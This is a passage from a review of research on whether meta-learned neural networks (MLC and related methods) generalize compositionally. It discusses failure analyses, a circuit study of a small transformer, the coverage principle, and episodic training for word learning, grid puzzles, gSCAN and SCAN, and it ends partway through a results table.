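Accuracy also depends on how a query divides into arguments. Willkomm and colleagues tested a rule that swaps the words on its left with those on its right, using seven-word queries. The network was right 74–78% of the time when one side was a single word, but only 36–51% of the time when both sides had several words, although the rule, the query length and the study examples were the same. The released networks show the same gap. A learner that had the rule "swap the two sides" should be unaffected by the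 length of each side.

Lake and Baroni's condition that a test episode must resemble the practised ones does not predict these declines, because every query lies within the practised bounds. The declines probably occur because long queries were rare during practice and a network needs more than a few examples of each kind. But this explanation considerably narrows the claim for MLC. It would then give reliable answers only to the kinds of query it has practised often, rather than to everything its grammars can produce.

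### A hundred queries in place of ten

Lake and Baroni's best network correctly answered all ten queries that people had received. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the grammar and the study examples and used Lake and Baroni's program to generate 100 other queries. They tested the network on each query with every possible pairing of words and meanings. It was always right on 51 queries, sometimes right on 24, and never right on 25.

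One query the network often gets wrong can be written as "wif blicket zup kiki zup fep", where "zup" is the word that appears only by itself in the study examples. It differs from the test query "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" only in its colour words. If "wif" is GREEN and "zup" is YELLOW, the answer is three YELLOWs followed by GREEN YELLOW GREEN. Both queries have six words and six-colour answers, so length cannot explain why the network handles one and often gets the other wrong.

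Across 4,320 pairings, the network answered this query correctly 46% of the time. In another 24% of cases, it put GREEN at both ends, which is what "blicket" would produce if it took everything to its right as its argument. The study examples only show "blicket" between single words, so Goodale and Mascarenhas treat this as an unintended but possible reading. Counting it as correct raises the score to 70%, and the other answers fit no reading of the query.

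The network was also right 62.1% of the time when the held-out word's colour was green, but only 16.1% when it was yellow. This gap appeared even though the pairing of words with colours is arbitrary and MLC shuffles it in every episode so that no colour is special.

Brenden Lake suggested that the fixed order of the study examples might be responsible. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled them, accuracy on the query rose from 46% to 64%, or to 86% with the alternative reading, so the original order had made the network look worse than it usually is. But a learner that had worked out the rules would have scored the same either way, because the order carries no information about the grammar. Accuracy also still differed widely between colours after shuffling, at 41.4% for yellow and 75.8% for red.

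### Confusing "twice" with "thrice"

To find weak spots, Woydt and colleagues sampled ten answers from the main released network for each query in the 200 checking episodes, then ranked the episodes by accuracy. The three lowest scored 41%, 52% and 54%.

In the lowest-scoring episode, one function word, which Woydt and colleagues call "twice", doubles whatever comes before it, and another, "thrice", triples it. Several study examples show "thrice" clearly, but only one contains "twice", and that example applies both functions to a single colour to give six circles. Since "thrice" accounts for a factor of three, "twice" must account for a factor of two. The network often tripled when it should have doubled, as if the two words meant the same thing.

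The network was also inconsistent about which words belong together. The query "A before B twice" could mean doubling only B or the whole phrase, and a study example with "thrice" supports the first reading. Some of the network's wrong answers fit the second reading, which would be an understandable mistake if the network made it every time. Others would require tripling the whole phrase, which fits neither the words nor the examples. Woydt and colleagues argue that a learner can make a consistent mistake by always applying the same wrong assumption, whereas erratic mistakes suggest that it has no stable rule.

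Their procedure somewhat understates the network's accuracy because it samples answers, and this network's training included imitated human mistakes. Willkomm and colleagues found that the network gets 95.7% of all checking queries right when it always gives its most probable answer, and 83.8% when it samples. The network trained only on correct answers gets 92.6% right with sampling. Still, random noise doesn't explain the weak episodes, because they are the same across networks. The "twice" episode had the lowest score for four of the five networks they tested, including one with a recurrent design, and the second lowest for the other.

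### More examples than in training

Giving an MLC network more examples of a grammar can ruin its performance. Willkomm and colleagues varied the number of study examples for networks trained only with 14. With 14 examples, the networks answered 90–92% of new queries correctly. With 40, the team's replication answered 2% correctly and Lake and Baroni's main network 15%. The two networks could no longer reliably copy the study examples either, reproducing only 4% and 27% of them, respectively.

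MLC probably fails because it takes the examples as a single input string, which with 40 examples is much longer than any in training. The recurrent network, which also keeps the examples in a separate memory, stayed at 80–83% with 14 to 40 examples. The failure is therefore more a problem of length than of understanding, and training with different numbers of examples may reduce it.

Retraining shows the same dependence on familiar conditions. A transformer that had practised with five study examples answered 71% of new queries correctly when tested with five. One that had practised with 25 examples answered only 25% correctly when tested with five, although both networks had the same information to work with.

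### Two functions that work separately but not together

Willkomm and colleagues also found a failure that neither length nor unfamiliar rules can explain. It involves two functions, both of a kind that is common in MLC's training data:

`x1 f x2 → [x2] [x1]`

`x1 g x2 → [x1] [x2]`

Suppose the words a, b, c and d mean RED, GREEN, BLUE and YELLOW, and the query is "a f b g c f d". The word f swaps its two sides, like "kiki", and g leaves them in order. The rule for f comes before the rule for g in the list, so it applies first.

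1. The interpreter splits the string at the last f, with "a f b g c" on the left and "d" on the right. Swapping them gives [d] [a f b g c].
2. In "a f b g c", f again applies before g. Its two sides are "a" and "b g c", and swapping them gives [b g c] [a].
3. The function g keeps its sides in order, so "b g c" is GREEN BLUE. The whole inner part is therefore GREEN BLUE RED.
4. Putting "d" in front gives YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED.

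To see which step goes wrong, Willkomm and colleagues posed three separate queries with the same study examples. The first was the inner part, "a f b g c". The second was the outer step with the inner result already filled in, "b c a f d", and the third was the full query, which has the same answer as the second. They tested 5,000 sets of queries, ten for each of 500 grammars. The network answered the inner query correctly in 100% of cases and the outer query in 98.8%, but never the full query.

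In 80.5% of cases, the network answered the full query with YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED, which reverses the whole string. That would be correct for "a f b f c f d", so the network behaved as if g were another f. It answered every query that used only f correctly, although these queries have the same length and number of functions as the full query. But reversing the whole string is enough to solve them, so the network could answer them without combining the functions step by step.

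The study examples don't explain the failure. They showed all the primitives, each function alone, and strings that combine f and g in both orders, and the network reproduced every one of them. Willkomm and colleagues also listed all the grammars that MLC's meta-grammar could produce and that fit these examples, and checked that they all lead to the same answer. Training on imitated human mistakes doesn't explain it either, because Lake and Baroni's network that was trained only on correct answers also scored 0%, though its errors were different. Its most common answer, in 54.0% of cases, was GREEN RED YELLOW BLUE, which would be correct if g came before f in the list.

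With the order of the rules exchanged, the corresponding query is "a g b f c g d". The network answered both parts correctly every time, but the full query in only 2.6% of cases. Accuracy on other mixtures of three functions was higher, between 26.1% and 98.8% depending on the mixture and the order of the rules. The network can therefore combine functions in some arrangements but not reliably in all of them, and a user could not tell from the study examples which ones will fail.

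Accuracy is similarly uneven on shorter queries. When the study examples contained "a f b g c" but no string with g before f, the network correctly answered 86.7% of the queries with the missing order if f came first in the list, but at most 12.4% if g came first in the list.

Willkomm and colleagues argue that Lake and Baroni's stated limits do not cover this failure, because the lengths, rules and episodes all lie within the practised range. Among the tests of released networks, this is the best evidence against MLC, since the network handles each piece correctly on its own but fails when they appear together. A possible defence is again that the network had too little practice, since most training queries apply at most one function. In *Compositional-ARC*'s visual puzzles, too, success on longer chains depends heavily on practice with shorter ones. More practice with three functions might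 well fix this query. Willkomm and colleagues reply that it would only add one more practised pattern, and they leave open whether wider training would remove the failure or move it to longer combinations. Nobody has given these queries to people, so it is also unknown how often people would get them right.

The network answers each query in one pass, without access to its answers to other queries, so its answers can contradict each other. Woydt and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of the method and argue that a learner should be able to state a rule, check it against the examples and correct it. The three-part test gives this idea some support. Querying the network for the inner part first and then inserting the result into the outer query would give the right answer in 98.8% of cases. But whoever did this would have to know where to split the string, which is a large part of what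 the network was supposed to learn.

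## Whether the networks learn rules or substitute into practised patterns

There are two main explanations of how episode-trained networks get new queries right. One is that the network infers the episode's rules from the study examples and applies them to the query. The other is that it finds a study example resembling the query and puts the query's symbols into that example's pattern, a substitution it has practised many thousands of times. Suppose the examples show that "dax fep" gives RED RED RED and that "wif" gives GREEN. For the query "wif fep", both procedures produce GREEN GREEN GREEN, so high accuracy on such queries fits either explanation.

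In a control built by Willkomm and colleagues, the network handled new pairings of familiar rule parts but mostly failed on rules with one changed property. This is the result to expect if it substitutes into practised patterns. A network that inferred rules should have handled both kinds, because an example specifies an unusual rule as completely as an ordinary one.

This result is less decisive than it seems, because a rule learner with a limited repertoire would show the same contrast. A learner that considered only the grammars MLC's meta-grammar can generate, and picked one that fit the examples, would be inferring rules, yet it would have no hypothesis in which the function word comes first. Failures inside the practised range are better evidence against rule learning. The limited rule learner would solve the three-function query "a f b g c f d", because every grammar it considers that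 fits the examples gives the same answer, but the real network never solved it.

### Inside a small transformer

The networks' internal computations offer more direct evidence. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026; first posted in 2025) traces how a transformer smaller than MLC's solves a simpler version of the task, in which each query applies one function to single words and no answer is longer than five colours. The network answered 94% of new episodes correctly.

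A transformer moves information between positions through attention heads, and training determines which positions each head copies from. To find the heads that matter, Tang and colleagues replaced the output of individual heads with an average value and measured how well the rest still worked. In one of their examples, A means RED, B means BLUE, D means PINK, and the study example "B S D" gives PINK BLUE PINK. The query is "A S B". The network solves it in three steps:

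1. Each colour in the study example's answer looks up the word it came from and the function word. Comparing their positions shows that PINK came from the third position and BLUE from the first, so the pattern is third, first, third.
2. Each word in the study examples looks up its position in the query and passes it to its colour. RED receives the label "first" and BLUE the label "third".
3. The decoder goes through the pattern and writes the colour with the matching label each time, which gives BLUE RED BLUE.

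To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position labels of two words while the network was running. As predicted, the head that writes the answer switched to the other colour. Shuffling the labels at random had no such systematic effect. Overall accuracy fell only to 76%, probably because other heads do the same job.

The pattern "third, first, third" amounts to the rule `u1 S u2 → [u2] [u1] [u2]` in another notation, so with a single function, substituting into an example is nearly the same as applying the function's rule. Tang and colleagues compare the circuit to role–filler binding, in which a symbolic system keeps the slots of a structure separate from whatever fills them. But the network does not seem to store the function, and apparently retrieves the pattern from the example each time. Simple classifiers trained to identify the function from the network's internal states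 did no better than chance, although they could have missed a more complicated encoding.

This mechanism would explain both halves of the control. It can follow any order of positions that an example shows, including orders that did not appear in training, but it relies on the function word being in second place. When Tang and colleagues moved the function word to the front, accuracy dropped to chance. They found similar heads in a network with three encoder and three decoder layers, but nobody has shown that MLC's own network works this way.

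Willkomm and colleagues rank the evidence for compositional ability on three levels. The weakest is accuracy on a benchmark, followed by behaviour under controlled changes. The strongest would be an explicit grammar, recovered from a network's internal computations and shown to predict its answers. The circuit falls short of this because it covers only one function at a time. Even a suitable internal structure may not be enough, since *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* cites evidence that transformers can have compositional representations without behaving compositionally.

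### Examples in the input and rules in the weights

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used a much simpler test to distinguish following a rule from judging by resemblance. Each item has two features. Items AX and AW have one label, BW has another, and the learner must label the new item BX. The simplest rule is that the first feature determines the label, so a learner that follows it gives BX the same label as BW. A learner that compares BX with stored examples chooses each label about half the time, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW.

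Transformers followed the rule every time when they learned the labels through their weights, but their choices split evenly when the labelled items were in the input and the weights stayed fixed. The earlier training on in-context learning had not favoured either strategy, since both solved its tasks.

Willkomm and colleagues cite this result in support of substitution, because MLC also learns from examples in its input. However, Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning can follow rules too. A transformer trained on sequences that only the rule could solve applied rules to new sequences in context. A language model with 70 billion weights, trained on ordinary text, also leaned towards the rule when the features were shapes and colours, while one with a billion weights relied almost entirely on resemblance. Training therefore matters more than the fact that the examples are in the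 input. Most of MLC's training queries apply at most one function, and a network can answer those by copying a pattern.

### Which fragments must occur together

The coverage principle states what a learner could achieve by substitution alone. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define it with tasks such as

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

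The learner sees three symbols and the answer t, but never the intermediate result of f₁. Suppose "a b e" and "c d e" have the same answer, and so do "a b g" and "c d g". The fragments "a b" and "c d" then share two contexts, e and g, which is evidence that they are interchangeable. Once the learner has seen the answer to "a b h", it can give the same answer to "c d h". The coverage of a training set is all the inputs that a learner can reach from a training example through such exchanges. Chang and colleagues write k for the number of shared contexts the learner needs before it treats two fragments as interchangeable.

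One study trained transformers on tasks whose functions were random tables, which left substituting interchangeable fragments of the input as nearly the only way to generalize. On inputs that could not be reached from the training data by substitution, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long training lasted. The network learned reachable inputs sooner when more shared contexts supported the substitution, and its internal representations of interchangeable fragments moved closer together.

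Chang and colleagues also proved that the number of training examples a substituting learner needs for the two-step task grows roughly as n^c, where n is the number of symbols and c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. They measured an exponent of 2.26, which means that doubling the number of symbols requires nearly five times as many examples. For three steps the exponent was 2.58, so doubling the symbols requires about six times as many. Enlarging the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights hardly changed the requirement.

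Willkomm and colleagues argue that this principle predicts MLC's failure on the three-function query, because combining more parts requires more coverage, which practice on the individual parts does not provide. They also point to *Compositional-ARC*, where removing two-step combinations from training lowered accuracy on three-step ones from 87% to 21%.

The comparison is loose, since Chang and colleagues studied in-weight learning and MLC learns each grammar in context. They also describe ways to generalize beyond coverage, such as reusing one operation at several points in a computation. A nested query could be solved this way, by putting the result of the inner function through the same steps again. MLC's network can answer the inner and outer parts separately but fails on the whole query, which suggests that it does not reliably reuse its own operations, though networks in general may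 be able to.

A network can also be accurate without forming a shared representation. In another of Chang and colleagues' tasks, one symbol affects the answer both directly and through the intermediate result, so two fragments with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also share that symbol. After extremely long training on most of the possible combinations, the network reached 96% accuracy, but it still represented the same intermediate result differently depending on the symbol.

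### What Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even a network that made no mistakes would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The easiest way to build such a mind is to store a list of the four sentences, and it would behave perfectly. But the list does not explain why every one of these minds has all four sentences rather than three of them, whereas a description in terms of a, b and the relation R does. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that networks could behave systematically, since they recommended treating networks as a theory of how a symbolic mind is physically built.

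Behaviour can still provide evidence about a network's internal workings. Russin and colleagues describe a test by the philosopher Gareth Evans, who imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred sentences. One speaker might have memorized the meaning of each sentence separately, while another knows the twenty words and a way of combining them. Both behave identically on the hundred sentences, but if they learn a new name in a single sentence, only the second speaker can then understand it with the other nine predicates. SCAN's "add jump" split is a test of this kind.

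Passing Evans's test is evidence for a compositional mechanism, but it doesn't explain why every mind of a given kind has one. That explanation has to come from the mechanism and its origin, and Tang and colleagues' circuit supplies part of it. The circuit gives a position label to any word with a known colour, so a network that uses it to interpret "A S B" should also be able to interpret "B S A". Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that such a network merely implements a symbolic system, which is the other half of their dilemma. The circuit is also learned in training, so the transformer design does not guarantee it.

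Russin and colleagues report that Robert Hadley objected in 1997 to requiring that systematicity follow necessarily from a system's architecture, since programmers can give symbolic systems gaps in systematicity too. The remaining difference is that only symbolic systems need extra rules to have gaps. Training that reliably removed a network's gaps would weaken this difference considerably.

### Competence and performance

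If the 1988 challenge is about competence, a defender of MLC could claim that the network has the right competence but something else interferes with its performance. A learner can identify a rule and still answer wrongly, but interference from limited capacity should affect equally demanding queries similarly. It cannot explain why the network always solved "a f b f c f d" and never "a f b g c f d", or why it failed when a function repeated a colour only once.

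Willkomm and colleagues think these failures are enough to reject the claim that MLC, as currently trained, resolves the challenge, whatever its internal representations are. They do not claim to have refuted MLC as a model of people, because nobody has tested people on the same queries.

### An inner learner and an outer learner

Russin and colleagues see meta-learning as a way for networks to acquire compositional behaviour without built-in rules. They distinguish an outer learner, which is gradient descent over many episodes, from an inner learner, which is the trained network reading the study examples. "Jump twice" is a new combination for the inner learner, even though the episode containing it comes from a range of tasks familiar to the outer learner. Ordinary generalization by the outer learner can therefore produce an inner learner that generalizes systematically. They extend this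 argument to the pretraining of large language models, which they regard as a kind of meta-learning, and suggest that human competence may arise in a similar way.

MLC's success on "add jump" supports the argument's central step, since the same transformer failed that test after ordinary training. The argument explains how a network could come to behave systematically, but not why that behaviour should extend to every combination. If the outer learner generalizes only to episodes like those it has practised, the inner learner will be systematic only within that range. MLC's failures on some combinations of practised functions suggest that the range can be narrower than the designers intended.

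The symbolic account explains why a mind with separate, reusable symbols is systematic, but it explains little about how a mind comes to have them. Meta-learning could in principle fill this gap if it produced a mechanism with reusable parts.

### Wider practice or explicit structure

One remedy is to widen the meta-training distribution, which can work within the widened range. Tang and colleagues' larger network practised functions with up to five arguments and answers of up to 16 symbols, and it reached 96.0% on new episodes. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of practice matters as well as its breadth, because their transformer generalized by rule after training on sequences that required a rule.

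Wider practice might also only move MLC's failure from combinations of three functions to longer ones. Willkomm and colleagues leave this possibility open. Chang and colleagues' scaling results suggest that fixing such failures by adding data would take a lot of it, since each extra step raised the amount required. Training a network to write out intermediate results lowered the exponent for three steps from 2.58 to 1.76, but it did not fully solve the task in which one symbol affects the answer in two ways.

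The other remedy is to build structure into the learner. Nye and colleagues' program-writing system, which solved every SCAN split, did this with explicit rules. *Compositional Meta-Learning Through Probabilistic Task Inference* (Bakermans, Tano and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among neural networks. Several small recurrent networks, called modules, each learn one reusable computation, and a separate gating network learns which module tends to follow which and how long each stays active.

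In the main experiment, every task transforms a list of six numbers over a series of time steps. There are six possible operations, each shifting the numbers along the list by a different amount. A task uses three of them in sequence, and each operation has a fixed duration of three, four or five steps. The model never receives a label for the task or its operations. During training, the modules learned the six shifts and the gating network learned their durations.

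The model solves a new task without changing its weights, by treating it as a problem of probabilistic inference:

1. It keeps many hypotheses at once about which modules have been active so far.
2. At each step, the gating network proposes the next module for each hypothesis, and that module predicts an output.
3. When the correct output is available, hypotheses that predicted it well multiply and the others die out.
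4. At the end, the model chooses the sequence of modules that best explains the whole example.

If feedback shows that a four-step operation has just begun, the model can keep using that module for the remaining three steps without feedback. It can then consider every module that could come next until the next correct output rules most of them out. It recovered new tasks from single examples this way, even when it received the correct output at only a few steps, and it also handled a task four times as long as any in training.

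Bakermans and colleagues compared the model with simpler versions. An ordinary recurrent network given a label for each task learned the training tasks but failed on new ones. A version with modules but no gating network could infer new tasks when it received feedback at every step, but performed poorly when feedback was sparse. The modules therefore account for the ability to recombine, and the gating network lets the model do so with sparse feedback.

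This design comes closer to the kind of guarantee Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, because any module can in principle follow any other. But its tasks are much simpler than MLC's. They run operations in sequence, without nesting, and the model infers the order from the correct outputs of the task it is solving. The gating network's knowledge could also be a weakness, because a task with unfamiliar durations would conflict with what it has learned.

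Bakermans and colleagues call their results a proof of principle. The number of modules is fixed in advance, and training can be unstable because the gating network has little to learn from until the modules are useful and the modules learn poorly until the gating is consistent. They suggest adding a module whenever the existing modules cannot explain a new task. Tasks that they can already solve would then need no weight changes, and so could not cause catastrophic forgetting.

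## Episodic training of larger language models and on other tasks

MLC's network is small, but enlarging it does not seem to help much. Willkomm and colleagues gained little from widening it, and adding layers did not consistently raise accuracy. Researchers have therefore tried to scale the method by changing what a model is trained on, either by adding episodes to a language model's training or by designing episodes for other kinds of task.

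### Incentives and practice

In 2023, Lake and Baroni proposed training large language models by alternating between ordinary next-word prediction and episodes that keep introducing new words for the model to combine with familiar ones. They did not test the idea themselves.

Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, turned this approach into a general recipe. They argue that networks fail at many human skills because ordinary training neither rewards those skills nor lets the network practise them. In their recipe, each episode has demonstrations, queries that require the skill, and correct answers used to compute the loss. MLC episodes fit this format. To learn new categories from a few pictures, a network would see one or two labelled pictures of each category and then classify new ones, with different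 labels in every episode. For multi-step reasoning, episodes usually have no demonstrations, and the correct answer includes all the intermediate steps. Irie and Lake also apply the recipe to catastrophic forgetting.

Irie and Lake also describe the limits of episodic training. Someone usually has to design the program that generates the episodes, and some skills may not fit the format. A network that has practised breaking down one kind of problem will probably not break down a very different kind. This is Lake and Baroni's condition applied to whole skills instead of single grammars. Irie and Lake suggest that training ever larger models on ever more varied problems might overcome this limit, but call it an open challenge.

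### Learning new English words

*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Minnow, a training method close to Lake and Baroni's proposal. Minnow builds each episode from five English sentences that share an uncommon word, and replaces the word with a placeholder. If the word is "ski", the episode might include "Susie learned to ___ last winter" and "I saw Susie ___ fast down the snowy mountain". The model reads the sentences as one sequence and learns to predict every next word, so each sentence is a query for which the earlier sentences are the study examples. All hidden words share one placeholder, so the model cannot store a word's meaning in the placeholder's vector. The episodes come from ordinary text, so Minnow needs no artificial grammar.

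Wang and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch, mixing these episodes with batches of unrelated sentences for general language learning. They used two text collections, each roughly the amount of language a child hears in a year. One contains speech to children, with 7,790 words to learn in episodes. The other adds books, conversations between adults and encyclopedia articles, and has 15,821 words to learn.

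In the main test, the model sees four sentences for each of four unfamiliar words, then a new sentence with a gap. It chooses the word whose sentences make the new one most probable. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues compared their models with Meta's language model Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on far more text.

| Model | Speech to children | Mixed text |
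|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained with Minnow | 72% | 77% |
| Llama-3 8B | 71% | 78% |
| Llama-3 8B after further training with Minnow | 79% | 87% |

The small transformers matched Llama, which shows how much a model can gain from practising the right skill. But the comparison favours the small models, because the test sentences came from the same collections and had the same format as their training data. Llama saw the sentences as a list with "dax" in place of the hidden word, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a made-up word may mislead a pretrained model.

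A model can also solve this test by matching topics, since sentences about snow belong together whatever word is missing. Wang and colleagues therefore ran another test that removes this clue. The model sees one sentence for each of two new words of different classes, such as a noun and a verb, and then decides which word fits into a sentence on an unrelated subject. Llama chose correctly 64% of the time before Minnow training and 83% after it, where guessing would give 50%. This is better evidence of systematic generalization, because knowing a word's class allows someone to use it in a new sentence.

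The results are mixed when the model writes its own sentences. With GPT-4o as the judge, the Minnow version of Llama won 52% of comparisons on ordinary words and the original won 32%, with the rest tied. For invented concepts, such as a cross between a cello and a bagpipe, Minnow improved the plain pretrained model but made Meta's instruction-tuned version worse. The instruction-tuned version with Minnow won 36% of comparisons against the original and lost 52%.

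When Wang and colleagues trained Llama further, they updated only the vectors for the placeholder and for the symbol that separates sentences. The trained vectors probably trigger an ability to learn words that Llama had already acquired in pretraining, since such a small change could hardly have taught it a new way to learn them.

Episodes also helped pretrained models in formal logic. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025), Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights learned from sets of logical formulas about made-up words. Replacing these words with other made-up words hardly affected accuracy. Replacing them with abstract symbols such as "x2435" lowered it, but the largest meta-trained model still scored 86.87%, compared with 57.81% for the baseline.

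### Pretraining as practice

Irie and Lake argue that ordinary pretraining already gives a language model some of this practice. The model is given the correct next word after each prediction, so it can reduce its errors by learning from earlier parts of the same text. An article that defines a term and then uses it in several new sentences works much like an episode, and textbooks provide worked solutions. They expect rare combinations to need additional training. They also note that large models train on trillions of words, whereas children learn a language from millions.

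Early tests suggest that this practice had limits. In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the 14 study examples of the coloured-circle task and asked for the answers to the ten queries. At best, it got 58.0% right, compared with 80.7% for people. It reached that score when all the queries were in one prompt and everything was sorted by answer length, which partly reveals how long each answer should be. The score fell to 39.0% when GPT-4 received one query at a time, and to 14.0% when the queries were together but in random order. Adding five complete MLC training episodes to the prompt did not help, as the best score with them was 33.0%.

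*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar weakness. Large language models did worse than very simple language models when they had to learn the rules of randomly generated languages from examples in the prompt. Random languages are unlike almost everything in a model's pretraining text, so this result fits the idea that in-context learning works best on familiar kinds of tasks. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced the ones tested.

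### Puzzles on a grid

Irie and Lake name the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, as a natural candidate for episodic training. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few grids before and after an unknown change and must apply the same change to a new grid.

In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues built simpler puzzles of this kind and trained a network on them with MLC. Each episode has a hidden grammar that links three cues to three transformations. For example, objects of a certain shape might turn clockwise, objects of a certain colour might move one cell to the right, and objects that appear with a particular second object might grow to the left. Six study examples show objects with one cue, and another six show objects with two. The query object has all three cues, so the network must apply all three transformations.

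The network practised on 82,908 episodes. The test queries used sets of three transformations that had not appeared together in the training queries. As a control, Mondorf and colleagues gave models three examples of the full three-step change, so the models did not have to combine anything.

| Model | Examples show the full change | Examples show only one or two steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% |
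| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.04% | 0.53% |
| 8-billion-weight model trained for ARC | 95.71% | 0.70% |
| The same, trained further on the test's study examples | – | 78.20% |
| MLC network, 5.7 million weights | 99.92% | 78.26% |

The general models, all from early 2025 or before, almost always got the colours right but rarely got the shapes right. In over 30% of its errors, o3-mini applied only one of the three transformations. However, the MLC network had trained on this exact type of puzzle tens of thousands of times, while the general models were given it for the first time in a single prompt, so the specialized model is a fairer comparison. It solved almost nothing until it trained on the test's study examples, and then it matched a network about 1,400 times smaller, so practice on the task mattered much more than size.

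Mondorf and colleagues repeated the experiment with four different divisions of the data, and the MLC network averaged 86.73%. Removing the one-step examples from the study examples lowered this to 75.27%. Removing the two-step examples lowered it to 21.01%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across the divisions. Mondorf and colleagues think it is much harder to combine three transformations directly than to build on pairs. But a learner that had worked out each cue's rule separately could have applied the rules one after another without seeing any pairs, so the drop is evidence that the network did not learn the rules this way. MLC's original network has similar trouble with longer chains of functions.

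The training data can be more varied without harming the method. With more directions of movement and more colours, the network scored 88.10%.

Ordinary training does much worse on similar puzzles. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2025) generated puzzles from 28 transformations and trained several small networks on 100,000 examples at a time. Each input included a code listing the transformations to apply, in order. The best network solved 81.0% of puzzles with combinations it had trained on, but only 0.1% of those with new pairs of familiar transformations. This resembles the failure of ordinary networks on SCAN's "add jump". The contrast with the MLC network's 78.26% suggests that episodic training helps, although the two sets of puzzles also differ in other ways.

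In a February 2026 version of the paper, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also tested general language models, giving them five examples in the prompt and one attempt at each puzzle. The prompts either named the transformations, as in "rotate90", or used codes such as "t1", whose meaning the model had to infer. The table shows how many of the 50 puzzles each of two models solved.

| Test puzzle | o3, names | o3, codes | Gemini 3 Pro, names | Gemini 3 Pro, codes |
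|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination shown in the examples | 19 | 13 | 39 | 28 |
| New pair, after single transformations and pairs | 4 | 8 | 14 | 18 |
| New pair, after pairs only | 0 | 1 | 11 | 4 (of 49) |
| Longer new sequence | 6 | 13 | 24 | 15 |

Gemini 3 Pro did better than the older o3 in every column, and it solved almost half of the longer sequences when the prompt named the transformations. It still lost much of its accuracy on new combinations. Each cell covers only 50 puzzles, so small differences mean little. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the table is weak evidence about the best current ones.

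### Instructions that depend on a scene

One objection to Lake's 2019 method was that it was unclear where the study examples for a real query would come from. In *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) had the system generate its own. They used gSCAN, a benchmark in which an agent on a small grid receives instructions such as "push a red square while spinning" and must produce exactly the right actions. In the hardest test their method could handle, the instruction combines "pull" with "while spinning", which never occur together in training, and the agent has to make four left turns before each pull.

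The training set often has no suitable study example for such a query, because the right actions depend on where the agent and the objects are. Even the most similar scene in the training data typically differs in about 10 of 36 cells. The system, called DemoGen, therefore creates examples for the current scene:

1. A language model hides about a fifth of the words in the query and fills the gaps again. It does this many times, which yields related instructions.
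2. A scoring model keeps the 16 instructions that seem most likely to occur in this scene.
3. An ordinary transformer writes the actions for each of them.
4. Another transformer reads the 16 instructions with their actions, followed by the query, and writes the answer.

The last transformer is trained with the action symbols shuffled at every step, much as in MLC's version of SCAN. Its training data never include the correct answer to the new combination in its ordinary, unshuffled form, but they do include other actions in the same pattern, such as pushing while spinning.

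DemoGen raised accuracy on "pull while spinning" from 22% to 80%. Searching the training data for examples reached 56% at best, and examples that Spilsbury and colleagues chose with knowledge of the task reached 86%. On instructions that a language model had rephrased to sound more natural, DemoGen scored 59% and an ordinary transformer scored 19%. Accuracy was only 18% without the shuffling, and 21% when the examples did not include the query's verb. DemoGen worked even though only 56% of the examples it generated for this test were both possible in the scene and correct.

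Two other gSCAN tests remained unsolved. DemoGen scored 3% when the target lay to the south-west of the agent, a direction absent from training, and 0% on the new adverb "cautiously". Spilsbury and colleagues attribute these failures to how few training answers have the required pattern of actions once the symbols are shuffled. The share is 6% for the first test and 0.0001% for the second. This count measures how closely the practice resembles the test, which Lake and Baroni's condition does not. The count explains the failure on "cautiously" well, but 6% of some 360,000 demonstrations is still more than 20,000, so rarity alone does not convincingly explain the south-west failure.

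### Rewarding whole answers

All these methods reward a model for predicting each symbol of the correct answer. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for the quality of the complete answer it writes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu compared the two kinds of training on SCAN, COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery. They used pretrained models from 2024, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion.

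Each model first trained on the correct answers in the ordinary way, because reinforcement learning was unstable without this step. The model then wrote eight answers to each training input. The algorithm made answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable, while limiting how far the model could move from its starting point.

Fu and Liu tried two rewards. The simple reward is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for anything else. The composite reward gives partial credit. It is 0.1 times the share of the correct primitives that appear in the answer, plus 0.2 times the share of positions where the answer's pattern is right. If the command is "jump twice and turn left" and the model answers RUN RUN LTURN, the answer has one of the two correct primitives, and its pattern of two identical actions followed by a different one is entirely right. The reward is 0.1 × 0.5 +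 0.2 × 1 = 0.25, out of a possible 0.3.

| Test | Llama, ordinary | Llama, simple reward | Llama, composite reward | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, simple reward | Qwen, composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.88% | 18.49% | 23.44% | 18.41% | 22.68% | 21.81% |
| SCAN, turn left | 69.03% | 71.52% | 70.74% | 78.06% | 79.13% | 78.76% |
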